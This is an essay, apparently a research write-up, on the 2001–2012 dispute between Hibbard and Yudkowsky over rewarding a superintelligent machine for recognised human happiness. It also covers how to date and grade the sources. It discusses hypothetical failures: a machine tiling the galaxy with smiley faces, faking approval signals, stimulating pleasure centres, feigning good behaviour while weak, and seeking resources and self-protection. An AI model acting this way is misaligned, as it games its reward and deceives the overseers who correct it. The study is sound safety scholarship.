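# Reconstructing early AI safety arguments from the record, and testing whether deep learning changed them

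## The early writers, their texts and the terms they used

Between about 2001 and 2008, a small group of writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, argued about what goals a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) would have and how its builders could make it safe. People in AI safety still cite their arguments, but most readers know them through summaries and quotations picked by opponents. Nobody in those years had built anything like today's language models, and Yudkowsky and Hibbard were reasoning about learning machines far beyond any they could test.

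Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested that machines learn to recognise human happiness and treat it as their reward. In a 2006 draft, Yudkowsky argued that such a machine might instead fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. He returned to the dispute in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*, which other writers were still linking to in 2025. A typical reader first meets the dispute partway through, perhaps in a forum thread about whether language models understand human values, and may read there the false claim that Hibbard himself proposed the smiley-face machine.

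The reader therefore first has to establish what an author claimed, by finding a primary source (a text the author wrote, in a version with a known date) and working out what the author asserted in it. She then has to test that claim against what engineers have since learned from building machine learning systems. If she skips the first step, she may use evidence from the 2020s to judge an argument that nobody made.

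### The people

Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979, taught himself and attended neither high school nor college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. ("Singularity" was the group's word for the point at which machines smarter than people take over technical progress.) The institute's first purpose was to speed up AI. Yudkowsky then came to think that a machine smarter than people could be dangerous, and he turned to what he named "Friendly AI", the design of a machine whose goals would be good for people. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute by 2012, called this "a complete U-Turn" in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Two quotations from Yudkowsky a few years apart may therefore contradict each other even if both are accurate.

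The Singularity Institute was tiny. In its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the staff asked major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of which would go toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. His longer texts from these years include *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent machine, and the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which contains the smiley-face passage. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

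Hibbard, by contrast, worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He was the main author of Vis5D, a program that let users explore data such as a weather simulation as a moving three-dimensional image. He had been interested in AI since taking a course in 1969, and he also ran a Machine Intelligence Project at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC), in which he looked for connections between neuroscience and computer science. He published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002.

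Hibbard, the target of the smiley-face argument, saw danger in AI. In the 2001 text he wanted regulations requiring that intelligent machines love all humans, and he called it "very dangerous" to give them any values in their own interests. In 2012 he told Muehlhauser that he feared machines serving "wealthy and powerful human masters" more than he feared a technical accident. The Singularity Institute, which he had criticised for years, gave him its prize for the best safety paper at a conference that year, and he became one of its research associates.

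Three other writers come up often. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which included Yudkowsky's chapter, and later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-driven system would seek resources and protect itself unless its designers took care to prevent it. Robin Hanson, an economist, shared a blog with Yudkowsky, where the two debated in late 2008 whether AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly.

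### Where they argued

Very little of this took place in journals. Much of it began on the Extropians mailing list, an email group for people interested in future technology. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser dates the list to 1991 and credits its members with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. He also reports that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions before 1998 private, so part of the record of how these ideas began is unavailable. Later discussions are easier to trace. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated whether people could understand minds greater than their own. Yudkowsky took part, as did Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer whose essay had prompted the discussion.

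Smaller lists split off. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced one for "Singularitarians", named the Extropians list as its parent, and complained that the parent gave too little time to practical matters. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described another, SL4, as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. That preference often makes a message quoted alone hard for later readers to understand, because people who posted on SL4 assumed that everyone had followed the earlier threads and left their assumptions unstated.

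The exchange over the smiley faces shows how a text moved through these places. On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006, *Two draft papers*) sent drafts of two chapters for Bostrom's volume to SL4 and seven other addresses, and asked to hear of any "gross mistakes". Hanson (2006, *Two draft papers*) replied within a week that the chapter on cognitive biases was excellent but that he had reservations about the one on AI. Hibbard objected by email, then put his case on his university web page in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), with links to the messages on both sides. Yudkowsky (2007) put the AI chapter on his personal site, labelled as a draft for the 2008 book.

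Personal pages like these hold material that exists in few other places. Hibbard's *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists his writings from 2001 to 2023 with dates, including letters that the *New York Times* did not print and a September 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". VisFiles was his regular column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, which he ran for some years before handing it over to a successor in *Goodbye* (Hibbard, 2003). The 2001 proposal first appeared in that column. Yudkowsky told his blog readers that it had appeared in "a peer-reviewed journal", which seems to overstate the review it received, since Hibbard ran the column himself.

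By 2008 the argument had moved to blogs. Yudkowsky and Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias from 2006 to 2009. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in February 2009, and the site now hosts his older posts, including *Magical Categories*, with later comments below them. The first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the broad competence of a person), held in March 2008, gave Hibbard and others a more formal outlet.

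All of these writers had predecessors. Muehlhauser's timeline goes back to Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would displace people. It includes a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, in which robots built to guard men from harm end up lobotomising those who resist, and the mathematician I. J. Good's 1959 account of machines that design better machines. "Early" here means early in the modern debate, and finding an idea first in Yudkowsky or Hibbard is poor evidence that either man invented it.

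### The machine-learning terms

A *neural network* is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds the results and passes on an output that depends on the sum. For example, a network for recognizing handwritten digits might take the brightness of each pixel in a picture as input. Its last layer might then return ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the largest counts as the answer. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand.

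In *supervised learning* the procedure works from examples that people have labelled. An engineer might collect a thousand photographs of faces, each labelled "happy" or "unhappy", and let the procedure adjust the weights until the network's answers match the labels. Her aim is for the network to label new photographs correctly, and a perfect score on the thousand examples does not guarantee that it will.

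*Reinforcement learning* (RL) needs no labelled answers. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour so as to get more. A backgammon program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and have to discover for itself which moves led to the wins. The usual aim is to make a discounted sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29.

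Hibbard used the term "RL" more loosely than most, and his 2006 dispute with Yudkowsky is hard to follow without knowing this. In his reply, he described RL as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, and complained that Yudkowsky had confused it with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network (a network in which numbers pass in only one direction). In his 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, he explained that he had informally applied the term to any agent that maximises a discounted sum of future utility, whereas in standard usage the reward comes from the agent's environment.

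A *utility function* is a rule that scores outcomes, and an agent that has one is supposed to choose the action with the best average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Take a self-driving taxi that scores an arrival on time as 10, a late arrival as 4 and a crash as −1,000. On the motorway the chances are 90% on time, 9.9% late and 0.1% crash:

0.9 × 10 + 0.099 × 4 + 0.001 × (−1,000) ≈ 8.4

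On the back road the probabilities are 50%, 49.99% and 0.01%, which gives an average score of about 6.9, so the taxi takes the motorway. If the score for a crash changes to −10,000, the motorway's average falls to about −0.6 and the back road's only to 6.0, so the taxi takes the back road instead. The early writers worried about the same problem on a much larger scale, where a very capable machine would act on the scores it had, even if its designers had got some wrong or left some out.

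*Deep learning* means training neural networks with many layers. In a network that sorts photographs, the first layers typically learn to respond to edges, later ones to shapes such as an eye or a wheel, and the last to whole objects, without programmers specifying the edges or shapes.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) combines several of these pieces. A language model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, writes two answers to the same question, and a person marks the better one. Engineers collect many such judgements and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then use RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In Hibbard's 2001 sketch, one machine similarly learns to judge human reactions, and its judgements are used to reward another. The resemblance is loose, since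 Hibbard had in mind faces and voices and a machine of superhuman intelligence, but it is close enough to justify revisiting his dispute with Yudkowsky.

### What neural networks could do, and when that changed

In 2001 Hibbard remarked that many AI researchers had turned from hand-written rules to neural networks and other learning machines. Their networks were small. Banks used them to read handwritten cheques, and in the early 1990s one learned backgammon by playing against itself and nearly matched the best human players. But no network of the 1990s could reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph, hold a conversation or write a usable page. Computers were slow, large collections of labelled data were scarce, and networks with many layers were hard to train. Other statistical methods did better on many tasks.

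Hibbard and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from this. Hibbard pointed to recent systems that recognized individual faces in surveillance video, and took it as obvious that recognition would keep improving. Yudkowsky mocked the idea that a network could learn a complicated concept from examples, comparing it to training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to generate winning ones. People in the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple, he wrote, but it was not. That was a fair description in 2008. Chess has since become a weaker example for his argument, though it does not clearly refute him. AlphaZero, the program DeepMind announced in 2017, used a neural network to beat the strongest conventional chess program of its day, but it learned by playing itself and searched ahead through possible moves, so it did more than learn from records of old games.

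Three dates mark the change. In 2012 a deep network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Its five best guesses left out the right category for about 15% of the photographs, against 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years most work on image recognition used deep networks. Large language models arrived around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights that could translate, summarise and answer questions after seeing a few examples in its input. Assistants trained with RLHF followed in 2022 and reached the public that November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

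Hibbard had partly anticipated this. In April 2012, a few months before the ImageNet result, he told Muehlhauser that programs that learned from large amounts of real language, though "still inaccurate", were beating the rules linguists had spent generations writing. He concluded that people could not write accurate rules for their values either, and that a machine would have to learn those values. Muehlhauser agreed that any written summary of human values would be inaccurate, but he doubted that a machine would be motivated to act on those values just because it could learn them. His doubt does not depend on how well the networks of 2012 worked.

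## Finding, dating and grading the original texts

Hibbard had been revising his 2001 proposal for years when he discussed machines learning human values with Muehlhauser in July 2012. Two months later he announced that the proposal contained an error and that a newer paper replaced it. A writer who now quotes the 2001 text as "Hibbard's view" without giving its date presents a withdrawn position as current. Quotations from Yudkowsky also need dates, because he gave up his earlier ideas on the subject at least twice.

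A reader can avoid most such mistakes by handling the texts in a fixed order:

1. List every version she can find, including drafts, translations, reprints and later restatements of the same idea.
2. Date each version, and note where the date comes from.
3. Find out which later text, if any, the author meant to replace it.
4. Grade it by how much thought and checking probably went into it. An email ranks lowest, followed by a blog post, a column, a paper that referees have reviewed and a book.
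5. Record anything the author later wrote about it, such as a retraction or a clarifying note.

The grade is a guide to how strictly to hold an author to his wording, not to whether he was right. It is only rough, because some books are never peer reviewed and a retraction still counts if the author makes it in an email.

### Hibbard's versions, 2001 to 2014

Hibbard described his three-page column of February 2001 as a summary of a book draft on his website. The version now at that address, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), is dated 7 April 2001, so he evidently replaced the draft he had summarised with a newer one. The column and the April draft are plainly related, since the draft's first three parts have almost the same titles as the column's main sections. The April text is good evidence of what Hibbard thought in April, but we cannot use it to establish what he left out of the column in February.

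Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* repeats the plan to hard-wire a learned recognition of happiness into a more powerful machine, but it is undated. It doesn't name a conference either, and Hibbard left it off his own list of writings. The file name contains "2002", which is weak evidence because a file can be given any name. The contents are stronger evidence. The newest works cited are from 2000, and Hibbard has called the February 2001 column his first publication about intelligent machines, so the paper is probably later than that. The paper also argues that consciousness is a kind of simulator that lets a brain connect an action with a much later reward. That idea is missing from the column, but Hibbard presented a paper on it at a consciousness conference in April 2002. "About 2002" is therefore a reasonable date, which puts the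 paper close to his book of that year.

The dated list on Hibbard's website covers most of the later versions. He wrote "Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research" for a 2004 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He put "The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines" online in July 2005, and published "The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in January 2008. These dates need some care because he lists the 2004 paper under July, although it was for AAAI's Fall Symposium, and he had already given the 2008 paper as a talk in May 2007.

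A lower-graded text can give an author's more current views. Hibbard's 2005 paper seems to have gone straight onto his website, so it ranks below the symposium paper, but in June 2006 he referred Yudkowsky to it for his more refined views.

Hibbard has retracted parts of his proposal twice, for different reasons. In the June 2006 emails he repudiated hard-wired recognition and asked Yudkowsky to cite the 2004 paper, which he said contained nothing he repudiated "yet". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), he conceded that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He traced this error through the 2001, 2004 and 2008 texts, and credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, two researchers who study idealised learning agents, with describing the general problem. A writer who knew only about the 2006 retraction would think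 the 2004 paper still stood. Hibbard still maintained that the smiley-face argument was mistaken, but added that his admission of the "true error" had made it moot.

Hibbard named "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", the 2012 conference paper that won the Singularity Institute's prize, as the replacement. Earlier that year he had published a journal article, "Model-based Utility Functions", on how to stop a machine from deluding itself in order to score well. He covered his work on AI in a book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2014. He still stood by the conference paper in October 2019, when he wrote that Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* vindicated ideas in it. The 2012 paper or the 2014 book is therefore the right source for Hibbard's considered position, while the 2001 column is the right one for working out what Yudkowsky was attacking.

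### Did the 2001 text appear in a peer-reviewed journal?

In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky (2006, *Re: Two draft papers*) told Hibbard that his example of failure was an idea Hibbard had "published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2001". That seems to be wrong, though Yudkowsky described the idea the same way on his blog two years later. The point mattered to the quarrel because Hibbard felt that the chapter treated him unfairly. Yudkowsky had told him on 6 June that plenty of AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had picked Hibbard because Hibbard had published the comment.

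*Computer Graphics* was the newsletter of ACM SIGGRAPH, the computer-graphics group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Until 1992 the group also printed the refereed papers from its annual conference as an issue of *Computer Graphics*. Readers who know the title from citations to those papers could easily assume that everything in it was refereed. Bibliographies make this mistake easier. Netlib, an online library of mathematical software and references, lists one of Hibbard's VisFiles columns from 2000 as an "Article" in a "journal", as it would a refereed paper.

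The evidence from 2001 suggests that the text was a column. Hibbard twice called it "this column" in its opening paragraph, and he excused himself for leaving the column's usual subject, visualisation. He also cited his May 1999 VisFiles column. On the contents page of the April 2001 draft, he linked to the text as a summary of the book "in a Computer Graphics VisFiles column". He wrote that description five years before the dispute, when he had no reason to play the text down. The style also fits a column, since he invited readers' comments and ended with a message telling future superintelligent machines that he wished he could laugh at their jokes.

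Hibbard ran the column himself, and the newsletter's editor presumably read his copy. A bibliographic record cannot show whether anyone else did, but checking the editorial policy in issues from those years would settle it. Unless that policy shows that columns were refereed, "a column in a professional society's newsletter" is the accurate description.

Yudkowsky probably made a slip. In the same email he also wrongly called the 2004 symposium paper a "journal paper". That mistake did not help his case, because he was explaining why he would not quote the paper and had made it sound more authoritative than it was.

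The correction lowers the grade of one text, but Hibbard repeated the plan in the conference paper of about 2002, so it is fair to treat it as his position in those years. The lack of peer review also has no bearing on how safe a machine built to the plan would be.

### Yudkowsky's versions, 1996 to 2009

Yudkowsky began writing about superintelligence in 1996, as a teenager who wanted it to arrive soon. He looked back on his early views in a series of blog posts in September 2008, one of them titled "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth". He had believed that a superintelligence would work out for itself what was right and then do it, so its builders needed only to make it intelligent. By 2008 he thought this was disastrously wrong and was telling the story as a warning. The posts are excellent evidence that he had abandoned the view, but the essays he posted in the 1990s are a better source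 for how he put it at the time.

By 2001, when he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had partly changed his position. He was now trying to design the machine's goals deliberately, but he also imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would act well even if all its programmers had misjudged what that meant. He made clear that this was an ideal, described before considering any trade-offs. In the same chapter he promised to argue that worries about machines exploiting loopholes in their instructions were "mostly anthropomorphic". He added that if a machine fully understood the judgements people make in such cases, its designers might not need to compromise. An opponent could quote that remark today as an admission that understanding human values is enough, but Yudkowsky wrote it at 21, five years before the smiley-face passage.

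*Creating Friendly AI* has an unusually good version history, which Yudkowsky printed at the back. The text began as a section of his older document "Coding a Transhuman AI". He put an unfinished version online on 16 January 2001 without linking to it, opened it to comments on 18 April, and released version 1.0 on 15 June. Over those five months it grew from 187 to 909 kilobytes, and two intermediate versions never went online. A quotation from April 2001 may therefore not appear in version 1.0.

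The PDF now in circulation is a still later version. Its title page uses the Singularity Institute's present name, so it dates from 2013 or later. Its reference list includes an article from 2002 and a web page accessed on 24 November 2012. Someone at the institute clearly typeset the text again and revised at least the references. A careful writer would cite it as a 2001 text in a later edition and check any disputed sentence against an early copy.

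Yudkowsky himself replaced *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2006. When he sent out the draft of his risk chapter, he called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to redirect their links from the book. The announcement survives because Hibbard quoted it in his reply the next day (2006, *Re: Two draft papers*). A week later, Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely had not repudiated everything in the book. Yudkowsky answered that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except possibly a section in which he had rederived the value of information (a standard result about how much it is worth to learn something before deciding). He added that some of his criticisms of other people's methods still held.

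His answer is good evidence that by 2006 he no longer defended the designs in *Creating Friendly AI*, but it doesn't undermine the book's criticisms. He was writing an email, and he qualified his answer with "offhand". He also had a reason to be hard on his own mistakes, because he was urging Hibbard to let an old one stand in print as a warning. Still, few people would disparage their own book-length work on four mailing lists unless they meant it.

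The institute posted "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" on its website in 2004, between the book and the chapter. In it Yudkowsky proposed that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He joked at the start that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. The proposal changed its name, so a search for early reactions needs to include both versions. Hibbard criticized the "Collective Volition Theory" in December 2005, and Yudkowsky wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in an email six months later.

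The risk chapter went through at least two drafts before the book came out. In the announcement of June 2006 its title was "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". The draft of 31 August, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), survives in a Korean translation. By then Yudkowsky had added the footnote he promised Hibbard on 12 June, which linked to Hibbard's reply and said that the 2004 paper had superseded the 2001 proposal. Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, and most people cite the chapter under that year. That date can mislead readers, because Yudkowsky wrote that he had found no major existing work on the risks of AI to cite as of January 2006. Omohundro's paper on why advanced systems would seek resources appeared in 2008, so its absence from the chapter doesn't show that Yudkowsky overlooked it.

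The blog posts of 2007 to 2009 exist in several forms. Authors can edit their LessWrong posts at any time, and in 2015 the institute published an edited selection as a book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The debate with Hanson also became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). A claim from that volume should be dated to the original post, usually late 2008. Authors also add notes to old posts, as Yudkowsky did in 2024 to a 2007 parable about wishes. His note is a primary source for what he thought in 2024 but a recollection of what he meant in 2007, so readers should weigh it against what he wrote at the time.

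### How copies go wrong

Software that extracts plain text from a PDF often corrupts numbers by dropping superscripts. In the text of the Korean translation, a computer that performs 10²⁵ operations a second appears to perform 1025. The Planck time, the shortest interval that makes physical sense, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, but it comes out as 5*1044, or nearly an hour and a half. The glossary entry for "tera" in *Creating Friendly AI* likewise has 1012 instead of 10¹².

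A reader will usually spot errors like these, but some look plausible. Suppose a picture has 16 pixels, each black or white. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible pictures, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways of sorting them all into "happy" and "unhappy". Yudkowsky's argument about classifiers depends on numbers this large, because a few labelled examples still leave a huge number of those sortings open. A copy that loses the superscript gives 265536, which looks like an ordinary number, but the correct number has 19,729 digits.

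Footnotes are easy to lose as well, and two in the risk chapter qualify the main text. Yudkowsky illustrates the smiley-face problem with a story about an army neural network that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks. In a footnote he warns that the story may never have happened and that he could not find a first-hand account. The next footnote is the one about Hibbard's reply. Someone who copies only the main text therefore presents a doubtful story as fact and a superseded proposal as current.

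Translators introduce changes of their own. Hibbard's sentence about machines that learn to predict the future gives the example of investors forecasting the prices of securities, which the Korean text omits without an ellipsis. The authorised Japanese translation of the column, published in November 2001, is more careful. The translator put his additions in square brackets and told readers when he replaced the American magazine's name with that of his own magazine. Even so, he changed the size of Hibbard's artificial brains from "millions or billions" of times larger than ours to tens of thousands or hundreds of millions of times larger. Hibbard also described a society of uploaded human minds, banned from Earth, who compete vigorously in space. In the Japanese version, they may not compete for space on Earth. Quoting a translation is reasonable when it preserves a lost draft, but the exact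 words should come from the original wherever one exists.

Emails raise their own problems of attribution and dating. In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky quoted long passages from Hibbard and marked each line with an angle bracket. If a copy runs the lines together, a sentence such as "I continue to believe that RL is critical" seems to be Yudkowsky's when it is Hibbard's. The message also has two dates. The sender's header gives 12 June, 17:34 Pacific time, and the line the receiving mail system added gives 13 June. The sender's date is the one to cite.

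### What archives and authors' own pages can prove

Old links often fail. Yudkowsky announced his 2006 draft with an address on singinst.org, the institute's site before its name change. The usual remedy is the Wayback Machine, a public archive that has saved copies of web pages since 1996. A saved copy shows that the text was at that address on that date, but the author may have written it years earlier. The lack of a copy proves very little, because the archive misses many pages and site owners can ask it to remove others.

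Which archived copy to use also depends on the question. In the current PDF of *Creating Friendly AI*, some links to the institute's "Guidelines on Friendly AI" lead to a copy that the archive saved on 22 July 2011. The institute released the guidelines in June 2001, and Hibbard published a critique of them in May 2003. Judging whether he read them fairly requires a copy from before May 2003, because the institute could have revised the page in the eight years after that.

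An author's own page is good evidence of what he is willing to have under his name, but weaker evidence of when he wrote it. Yudkowsky's page for his risk chapter has a 2007 copyright line and a credit to the institute under its present name, which it adopted in 2013, so somebody edited the page that year or later without changing the date.

Hibbard is more candid than most in listing his writings. He includes the unprinted letters and a paper that a 2009 workshop rejected, which suggests that he was not trying to make his record look better. But he leaves out the 2002 book and the undated conference paper, so a reader who relied only on the list would miss his longest early statement of the idea.

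Hibbard also keeps the 2006 emails on his site. A second site has the 5 June message, but that copy also seems to be Hibbard's own, with the same header down to the second, so it adds no independent support. The emails went to four mailing lists, and an archive kept by someone other than Hibbard or Yudkowsky would be a better check on the wording.

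## What Hibbard proposed and what Yudkowsky said was wrong with it

### The 2001 column

Hibbard thought that any laws for robots would fail, because laws are always ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. This included the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots in 1942, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Hibbard worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer" looking for loopholes. Built-in values such as hunger and the avoidance of pain guide what animals learn to do, and he wanted designers to choose such values for machines. He chose "unconditional love for all humans".

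His technical plan fills one paragraph of the column and has four steps:

1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more complex machines, which then receive positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when people are unhappy.
3. Have the machines learn to predict future human happiness, and use those predictions as values too.
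4. Do the same for measures of quality of life, such as health and wealth.

Hibbard named no algorithm and gave no formula for combining these values. These gaps are not surprising, since he was writing for computer-graphics specialists about machines he expected within about a hundred years. He and Yudkowsky later filled in the gaps very differently.

In the next paragraph, Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number. If the number were average happiness, he wrote, the machine might receive reinforcement for causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose three people score 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, which gives an average of 6. If the third person dies, the average rises to 8.5. Hibbard suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. He did not explain how to build that into a machine that learns from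 rewards, which normally needs one number in the end.

Hibbard was plainly looking for ways a kind-sounding value could go wrong, and he noticed a second, smaller one. A loving machine might want to be with people who would rather be alone, so he proposed rewarding it when people wanted its company. It would then try to be attractive without forcing itself on anyone.

He was less clear about what the stronger machine would be rewarded for. He wrote that reinforcement would come "when we are happy", which makes people's happiness the goal. But he proposed to hard-wire the recogniser's learned judgement, so the machine would get its reward whenever the recogniser registered happiness, whether or not anybody was happy. Most of Yudkowsky's objections concern what a powerful machine would do when the recogniser's judgement doesn't match people's actual happiness.

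### Tiny mannequins, May 2003

Yudkowsky used other examples of the failure before the smiley faces. In May 2003 he and Hibbard were arguing on the SL4 list about the Singularity Institute's guidelines. On 29 May Yudkowsky attacked a definition of the machine's goal as happiness in "human facial expressions, voices and body language", with experts in human behaviour doing the training. He wrote that this goal would be satisfied by "euphoride", apparently an imaginary pleasure drug, or by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

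The mannequins fit Hibbard's proposal better than the smiley faces do, because a mannequin could also have a voice and body language. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the machine would appear to work at first. It might lack the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or it might behave well as a tactic because it calculated that it would lose a fight. He relied only on the first reason when he retold the story in his 2006 emails and his 2008 blog post. A reader of that post pointed out that a machine aiming at smiles would have a strong motive to trick its programmers.

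Hibbard answered the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a simple loop of stimulus and response, which had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine, he argued, would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model would connect human happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby, he wrote, starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, and learns from them to love its mother. One of his own simple values was the happy sound of his wife's voice, but he had never been tempted to drug her or to replace her with "a doll and a tape recording".

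That example is persuasive about Hibbard, but it doesn't establish how the machine would behave. He cares about his wife, and he listens to her voice to learn how she is. If he cared only about the sound, a recording would do. A machine with a good model of the world could distinguish his wife from a recording, but whether the difference affects what it does depends on what it is rewarded for, which Hibbard had not specified.

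Hibbard's stronger reply was that Yudkowsky's argument would apply to any "grounded" definition of values, meaning one that ties a word such as "happiness" to something a machine can detect. He said the institute's guidelines avoided the problem only by leaving their value words undefined, so designers could interpret them however they liked. This was a fair criticism of the guidelines, but it doesn't defend his own definition, because an objection can apply to every grounded definition and still be correct.

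Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would bring safety "by eliminating intelligence".

### Three complaints, June 2006

Three years later, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's plan in his draft chapter as an example of "technical failure", in which builders misunderstand what their own code does. He quoted Hibbard, then told the story of the army's tank-spotting network. He then imagined a network trained to recognise smiling human faces, and asked whether it would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If a superintelligence ran on such code, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

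On 5 June Hibbard sent three complaints to SL4 and other lists:

- The chapter mixed up his idea with the army's. He had never proposed using neural networks like theirs.
- It assumed a poor implementation. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognition more accurate than any human's, which tiny smiley faces would not fool.
- It criticised an old idea that he had since replaced.

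Yudkowsky answered all three the next day. He said the tank story illustrated a general problem with supervised learning, not specific to one network. He added that Hibbard had "not exhibited any algorithm" that avoided the problem, nor warned his readers about it, and that anyone whose proposal lacked mathematical detail could always say his own algorithm would be different. Yudkowsky thought only Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, was precise enough to rule out that reply. He had wanted to use AIXI as his example, but explaining it would have taken too much space, and the book's editors wanted him to quote named people.

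Hibbard was right that he had not specified a neural network, and Yudkowsky's draft could leave readers thinking that he had. But Yudkowsky also had a point, because Hibbard had proposed that machines learn from experience to recognize happiness and could not say which method would do this safely.

Yudkowsky spent longer on the second complaint. He wrote that people judge how stupid a mistake is by how far it falls from their own goal, and admitted that he had made this error for years. A network the size of a galaxy would make the same "foolish" mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. The machine doesn't read its code and check whether the programmers meant what they wrote, because "The AI *is* the code." While the machine is weak, it cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for doing so. Once it is strong enough to fill the galaxy, correction comes too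 late, because a vast number of smiley faces outweighs the programmers' frowns.

The third complaint was about a newer idea from Hibbard's 2004 paper, which had two sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the humans it currently recognised agreed with it. The second would learn how to act, and its reward would be the happiness that the first recognised. Nothing was permanently fixed, so the recognition could change as people did. Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between this and the 2001 plan. A week later he explained that the machine could manufacture tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" and count that as agreement.

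On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence, or that it could succeed at intelligence and must then fail at friendliness. To Hibbard, the tank network was just unintelligent, but the smiley-face machine was supposed to be brilliant at everything except recognising humans and their emotions, at which it failed absurdly. In his public reply, Hibbard called these "obvious contradictory assumptions" and added that even a simple feed-forward network could learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces.

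If Yudkowsky had to use an example, Hibbard wanted it to be a strong one, and he listed six conditions for a fair test. The machine must recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keep relearning how. It must give dead people the unhappiest possible score. It must combine people's scores in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to raise or lower the number of people. It must give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Finally, it must model what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect one another.

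The second condition fixes the problem Hibbard spotted in 2001. If a dead person counts as 0 and stays in the calculation, killing the unhappy person in the example above lowers the average from 6 to about 5.7. Yudkowsky rudely dismissed the whole list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" because the first condition assumes that the machine accurately recognizes human happiness, and he and Hibbard were arguing about whether training could make it do so.

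Another subscriber, Robin Lee Powell, raised an objection that accepted all six conditions. The machine could find people's pleasure centres, he wrote, and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June that the goal should be "long-term life satisfaction", which psychologists distinguish from immediate pleasure. He argued that most people would not call someone whose pleasure centres were permanently stimulated satisfied with life, and that the machine would share their judgement. Powell answered that it could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead, "or whatever". He said he would never do this to anyone because he cared what people said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's machine would aim only to make them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, since it is part of how they express their emotions, but he was not yet worried that the machine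 might change what they said.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

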